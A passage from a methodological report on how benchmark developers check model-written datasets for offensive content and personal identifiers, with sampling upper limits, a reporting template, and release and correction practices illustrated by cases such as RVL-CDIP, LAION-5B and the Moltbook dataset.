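If readers catch a share s of violations, the chance that they miss all of D violations is (1 − s)ᴰ. At a sensitivity of 70%, they would miss two violations 9% of the time and three 3% of the time, so the 95% upper limit is two. At a sensitivity of 20%, the limit is 13. The limit therefore depends on the annotators' sensitivity, which is missing. It could be low for some kinds of content, because the five criteria they had to judge concerned the quality of the questions and the knowledge and reasoning needed to answer them.

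Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *RepoGenesis*, make the strongest claim. Their benchmark covers 106 software projects with 2,335 tests, most of them written with the help of language models. According to the ethics statement, experts in code generation reviewed every sample and ensured that none contains private information or offensive content. In the same paragraph, they warn that "residual identifiers" may remain in material from the internet.

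The warning is the more believable of the two, since no manual review can guarantee that nothing is left. Offensive text is unlikely in software specifications, but identifiers are a realistic concern because the projects include a mail service and several user-management systems, whose tests normally need names and email addresses. Peng and colleagues mention removing content but don't say how much. The most useful addition would be the number of identifiers they found, ideally with the result of a pattern search run after the review.

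A long statement can still contain little information. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) lists toxicity classifiers with "conservative thresholds", lists of slurs, spot checks of a random sample, human review of borderline cases and a log of redactions. It has an unfilled note to "specify tool/version if applicable" where the classifier's name should be. The team may well have run these checks, but the passage would read the same if it hadn't. Reporting the threshold, the sample size and the number of redactions would take one line and give readers evidence that the checks were run.

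Readers who aren't satisfied with a statement can often check the data themselves. If the benchmark is public, they can read 100 randomly chosen items in under an hour.

### Statements about where the data came from

Some authors explain why they didn't think a check was necessary. Schaffelder and Gatt, in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, answered "no" to B4 in the shortened form that ACL 2026 used. They explained that their data came from public datasets or language models, that they collected nothing from human subjects, and that the harmful outputs came from a controlled experiment and contain no identifying information.

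The "no" is an honest answer. At about 40 words, this explanation would count as adequate in Jinnath and Zhao's analysis, but it doesn't describe a check. It supports a claim about where the data came from. However, public datasets can contain real names, and a controlled experiment limits who sees a model's output but not what the model writes. The last part of the explanation may be true, but it would be more convincing if it gave the number of outputs that someone searched for identifiers.

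*OSynth* (2026), a set of artificial meetings, relies on a similar argument. Its names, organisations and email addresses come from generated lists, and the developers describe any resemblance to real people as "coincidental and unintended". This rules out deliberate copying but not chance matches. It would help to know how many combinations of name and organisation matched someone in a search, and what share of the email addresses use reserved domains.

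The source of the data is sometimes a good reason to expect few problems. *SLIDEFORGE* (2026), which describes a system for editing presentation slides, reports that the slides were not systematically screened for offensive content. The reason it gives is that such content is very unlikely, because all the slides come from peer-reviewed academic conferences. That is plausible, and the paper is open about the lack of screening. Checking a random sample of 100 slides would have taken less than an hour and, if none were offensive, would have put an upper limit on the likely rate of offensive slides. The argument doesn't extend to personal details, though, since academics often put their email addresses on their slides.

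Other statements describe checks that haven't happened yet. *Beyond the Capability Boundary* (2026), which concerns AI agents that search the web, acknowledges that the agents' records may include private or offensive text from the pages they visit. It promises to filter and inspect the records before releasing them, but there is no result to judge until one is published with the data.

Advice to others can also look like a report of a check. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* recommends screening and human review, and it reports that people validated the scenarios that GPT-5 Pro wrote, but it does not report whether anyone searched them for names, addresses and phone numbers.

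### A reporting template

These gaps are easiest to fill during the check, because a year later nobody remembers how many items they read. The table lists what a group should record.

| Part of the check | What to report |
|---|---|
| Standard | The written definitions of offensive content and identifying information, the languages and countries they cover, and any harmful content that the benchmark needs |
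| Prompt | The exact wording of the prohibition, the generator and its version, and whether anyone compared its output with and without the prohibition |
| Screens | Each tool, its version and threshold, the fields it covered, the number of items it flagged, and its sensitivity and specificity on labelled items |
| Sampling method | How the group chose the items, and whether it did so before or after screening |
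| Sample size | The number of items read and the number in the set they came from |
| Readers | How many people read each item, which languages and groups they know well, and how many planted violations they caught |
| Findings | The number of violations of each kind, the number of doubtful items, and how often readers disagreed |
| Action taken | How many items the group removed or rewrote, and whether it searched for similar ones and took a new sample |
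| Upper limit | The limit, its confidence level and the reader sensitivity it assumes |

If there is room for only one sentence about the check, the sampling method, sample size and number of violations matter most. Readers can use these three to calculate an upper limit on the violation rate, but they can't reconstruct any that are missing.

A check that finds nine violations has been shown to catch something, unlike a check that finds none. Authors should therefore report the violations they found and removed, even if they are reluctant to admit them. The report should describe the violations by type and never reproduce a real person's phone number as an example.

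Suppose the research group confirmed nine of its classifier's 109 flags as violations, and then took its random sample of 100 from the items that the classifier had passed. Using the template, it could replace "We found no offensive content" with this:

> In the generation prompt (Appendix A), we told the model not to write offensive content or identifying information. We did not measure the effect of this instruction. A script searched every field for email addresses and phone numbers and found none outside our list of reserved values. A classifier then scored all 10,000 items. In a test, it caught 36 of 40 planted violations and wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 acceptable items. It flagged 109 items in the benchmark. We read them all against our written standard (Appendix B) and removed nine. A script then chose 100 of the 9,891 unflagged items at random. One reader, who had caught 28 of 40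 planted violations, found no violations in this sample. If that reader catches 70% of violations, up to 4.2% of the unflagged items could still violate the standard (one-sided 95% limit). The standard covers English as used in the United States and Britain.

That is too long for some papers, but it fits easily in an appendix, and ACL Rolling Review doesn't count the checklist toward a paper's page limit. The main text could have a shorter version:

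> We removed nine violations that a classifier had flagged. A reader then found none in a random sample of 100 unflagged items, so up to 4.2% of the unflagged items could still violate our standard (95% upper confidence limit, assuming the reader catches 70% of violations).

Either version makes the benchmark look worse than the original sentence did, although the data are the same. The group can fairly add its best estimate that the classifier missed about one violation, far fewer than the roughly 400 the limit allows.

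The lower number depends heavily on whether real violations resemble the planted ones. If the classifier catches only one real violation in ten, perhaps because most are insults without slurs, about 81 remain. The limit from the sample also depends on a test with planted items, but less heavily. It would rise only to 5.9% if the reader caught half of the violations instead of 70%. The group should report both numbers and what each assumes.

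## Releasing the data and correcting it afterwards

The research group estimates that its classifier missed about one violation, but its sample is consistent with roughly 400. Neither number measures the harm the remaining items could do, which depends on how serious each one is, who comes across it, how often people copy it, and whether anyone later trains a model on it.

### One insult and one home address

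If one violating item remains among the 10,000, the prevalence is 0.01% whether that item is a story in which a customer calls a shop assistant an idiot or one that gives a real woman's full name and home address.

The insult affects only the people who read it. Someone who looks at 100 random items has a 1% chance of seeing it, so if 1,000 users each do this, about ten will see it. Most of them will be mildly annoyed at worst, though it would matter more if a teacher gave the items to ten-year-olds.

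The address can harm the woman even if no ordinary user reads it. A stalker who knows her name can search the whole file in a second, so the other 9,999 items don't hide her. She never agreed to take part, and she probably doesn't know the benchmark exists.

The group might therefore reasonably accept ten mild insults in 10,000 items but not a single real address. A random sample can't show that the set contains no real addresses unless people read nearly all of it, so contact details need placeholders and every item needs a pattern search.

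Some offensive content is more harmful than the insult. A sexual story about a real, named student, for example, can harm that student for years. Private details also differ in how lasting they are. A leaked password is less lasting than an address because its owner can change it.

Users copy items into result files, code repositories and new datasets, and each copy gives strangers another place to find her address. If a developer trains a model on the copies, the repetition also makes the model more likely to memorise the address, as Makhlouf and colleagues found with email addresses. A chatbot could then give it to people who have never heard of the benchmark.

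### Text that appears after the checks

The group checked 10,000 items. If 20 teams each publish one model's answers to those items, they will release 200,000 answers that the group has never seen. Each team has to screen its own answers, and the error rates the group measured for its classifier may not hold for them.

Records of AI agents at work are harder to check because they include whatever the agent read. A question about who designed a bridge is harmless, but the web page an agent opens to answer it may list staff phone numbers or end in abusive comments. *Beyond the Capability Boundary* describes two steps planned before release. The team intends to remove or anonymise details that identify private individuals, unless the task needs them, and to leave out whole records with offensive content unrelated to the question. The paper describes these steps in the future tense, but its abstract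 already links to released material, so it's unclear whether the filtering came first.

Reading such records takes far longer than reading benchmark items. The team's trained agent correctly answered 164 of 304 training questions on its first attempt. A record could be up to 20,000 tokens long, which would take about an hour to read. If the team released one full-length record for each correct answer, one person would need about four working weeks to read them all.

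Agent records also contain identifying information that ordinary items rarely contain. *TrajLong* (2026) uses records of agents doing real software and office work. Besides names and phone numbers, its pipeline replaces personal file paths, internet addresses, internal company domains and the names that programmers attach to their changes. A folder name, for example, can contain someone's full name, which a search for email addresses would miss. The developers discard a whole record if it involves internal documents or prominently identifies a company. They judge privacy separately from safety because a harmless task can still expose confidential information.

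*CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark on detecting failures by AI agents, takes a stricter approach to free text. People who had shared agent templates online sometimes included their contact details in the descriptions. The developers deleted the descriptions from all 1,187 records concerned and kept sorted lists of words instead. A search for seven patterns, including email addresses and phone numbers, then found no matches. However, the records still point to their public sources so that others can check them, which means anyone can find the original text if it is still online. The developers also report one redaction in the file of stored predictions, so model output needs checking as well as items.

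Translation can introduce offensive or private content into data that the group has already checked. A translator who wants a story to sound natural in French may replace a reserved American phone number with a French one that belongs to somebody. A harmless green hat becomes an insult when the story is set in China. Whoever publishes a translation or an extension therefore needs to check the data again.

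### Open, gated and redacted releases

Developers can publish a dataset openly, give it only to people who apply (a gated release), or publish a version with the sensitive parts masked or left out (a redacted release).

| Release | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone can use the data and look for faults | The developers don't know who has copies |
| Gated | The developers can vet applicants and write to everyone who has a copy | Fewer outsiders can check the data, and an approved user can still leak it |
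| Redacted | Users don't receive the details that the developers removed | Missed details remain, and some items may stop working |

The calendar benchmark from *When 1+1 ≠ 2* is openly available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which suits questions about time zones and daylight saving. The developers can publish a correction, but because the licence is irrevocable, they can't withdraw the copyright permission to keep and share the older version.

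*BabelFake* (2026) needs more control because it contains the faces and voices of real people, in recordings and in fakes made from them. Its developers plan to give it only to verified academic researchers who sign an agreement, and to keep a list of recipients. If a participant withdraws, the developers will tell everyone on the list, and the agreement requires the recipients to delete that person's data. The developers can't check whether recipients have deleted the data, but they can use the list to contact them and ask.

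Different parts of a dataset can be released under different rules. *Reclassification Is All You Missed* (2026), a study of online health communities, plans to publish 6,940 synthetic posts openly. It will withhold the text of real Reddit posts and release the labels only as totals or without the links to individual posts. A benchmark group could similarly publish its items and restrict access to source documents and agent records.

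The choice is harder when a dataset contains harmful text on purpose. StreamSafe, the dataset from *SentGuard*, includes unsafe answers from models. The paper recommends either a gated release for researchers or a redacted public one, with content warnings, a description of sources and limitations, and a ban on using the data to identify private individuals. The release itself is uncertain, since the statement begins "If StreamSafe is released". The team also promises an open-source licence for its new annotations, so it would have to decide which parts to restrict to researchers.

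In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) plan a more open release for DiagSafe, a set of 3,489 model-written prompts that test whether models refuse harmful requests. They plan to offer it as a public download "for research use only", which restricts how people may use the prompts but not who can download them. Open release is easier to defend for DiagSafe than it would be for StreamSafe, because a request for dangerous instructions usually reveals less than an answer containing them.

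Content warnings help people who might read something upsetting, including the annotators and students who work with the data, but they don't protect people whose addresses are in it.

### Reporting a bad item

Users will find some faults that the developers missed, so they need a way to report them. Many projects rely on a public issue tracker alongside the data. This works for reporting a wrong answer, but a user who quotes a home address in a public report publishes it again.

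*When 1+1 ≠ 2* recommends a separate contact for concerns that people shouldn't first raise in public, such as privacy problems, but elsewhere it directs privacy concerns to the release repository. It also describes its measures as recommended practice that still needs documenting. A private email address at the top of the data page would give people a clear way to report these concerns privately.

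A reporting channel also needs a deadline for corrections. Li and colleagues promise to maintain a channel and to remove any real personal information "in a subsequent revision", without saying when. *HABIT* (2026), a set of videos of people for training robots, commits its developers to removing a participant's recordings from every copy they control within 14 business days. Almost three weeks is a long time for a home address to stay online. The research group could take the file down on the day of the report and restore it after fixing the item.

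The group shouldn't ask the woman to prove her identity, because that would mean collecting more of her private information. Replacing an address takes almost no work, so the group can believe her without proof.

But most people in her position will never send a report. The developers of LAION-5B, a collection of links to billions of web images, argued that a search tool would let people find their own pictures and ask for removal. Hong and colleagues object that this leaves the work to the people affected, and that others can use the same tool to gather information about them. A reporting channel therefore can't replace searching the data before release.

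### Copies that nobody can recall

The woman's address can stay in circulation after the group deletes it. The *HABIT* consent form warns participants that nobody can recall copies others have already downloaded. There seems to be no published case of developers withdrawing a model-written benchmark over offensive or private content, so the best evidence comes from other datasets.

The best-known withdrawal is that of LAION-5B, which its developers took down in December 2023 after the researcher David Thiel found links to child sexual abuse material in it. They released a new version without the detected links in August 2024, but this did not change the models that other people had already trained on the old one. Hong and colleagues see the wide influence of those models as evidence that people use a public dataset whatever its makers intended.

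Larson and Leach (2026) describe a correction in more detail in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and since 2015 it has been the standard test of whether models can sort documents by type. Larson and Leach report that 15,956 of the pages contain sensitive personal data, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers and 3,908 home addresses.

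A team of nine had found these by reading the pages, since the automatic tools were unreliable. Microsoft's detector missed about 30% of the pages with a Social Security number. The team didn't hire crowdworkers, partly because many more people would then have seen the numbers.

Larson and Leach replaced each detail with an invented one of the same type, in a matching font. Blacking the details out would have made some items in related datasets unanswerable. Replacement also means that readers can't assume a real number Larson and Leach missed is genuine. But the invented phone numbers and Social Security numbers follow ordinary formats, so some could belong to real people. Reserved values, where they exist, would avoid this but make missed numbers easier to spot.

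The correction came 11 years after the first release, and the version in general circulation still showed the original details. Four other datasets drawn wholly or partly from the same archive also contained Social Security numbers, so Larson and Leach had to correct those too. Correcting a benchmark doesn't change models already trained on the original data, and 22 of the 34 papers they surveyed described models trained on that archive or on data derived from it.

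The closest case with model-written text is *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026), a redacted collection of 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook, a site where AI agents write nearly everything. The agents had posted passwords, keys for paid software services and the secret phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. Before publishing the data, the researchers used software to mask these and other personal details. This changed 0.47% of the text fields, or roughly 12,500 if each title, post and comment counts as one field, though some were probably false alarms.

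Brach and colleagues warn that their release isn't guaranteed to be anonymous. They kept the post identifiers, and at least two other Moltbook datasets contain the same posts unmasked, so someone could probably look up a masked password there. Telling the owners to change their passwords would protect them better than masking the passwords in one dataset.

Brach and colleagues also trained a model on the cleaned posts. Its score on a truthfulness test fell from 37% to 19% after the heaviest training. But it fell to 21% after the same training on an equal number of Reddit posts, so most of the drop probably came from training on social media text in general. They didn't test whether a model would repeat a leaked password.

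Publishing a corrected version creates a further risk, because anyone with both versions can compare them and see which items changed. If the only change is one deleted item, they can easily find the address. The group can make this less obvious by publishing the deletion together with other corrections. Its list of changes should give the total for each kind of problem, without stating which item contained a real address.

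### Comparing scores across versions

Deleting a few items from a large benchmark barely changes the scores. If a model answers 70% of the group's 10,000 items correctly and the group deletes ten, the new score will be between 69.97% and 70.07%.

Deleting a whole seed can change the order of two close models. Suppose model A answers 7,010 of 10,000 items correctly and model B answers 7,000. The group deletes 50 items from one bad seed, of which A had answered 45 correctly and B only 30. A now has 6,965 correct answers out of the remaining 9,950 and B has 6,970, so B moves ahead.

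Replacing a personal detail usually changes the scores less than deleting the whole item. Larson and Leach ran a classifier on 445 résumés before and after replacing the personal data, and none of the labels changed. When they fixed all the benchmark's defects, including wrong labels and duplicate pages, the 13 models they retrained became 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate. The privacy correction evidently wasn't the main reason for this gain, at least if it affects other models as little as it affected that classifier.

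Every published score should therefore name the versions of both the data and the scoring program. The program's version matters in *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, for example, because time intervals appear in two different formats in the reference answers. The corrected scorer treats the two formats as equal, but a stricter program would not.

If the group only deletes items, it can recalculate old scores from saved answers. If it replaces or rewrites items, it has to run the models on the new ones. It should also delete the saved answers to any item that contained a real address, because a model may have repeated the address.
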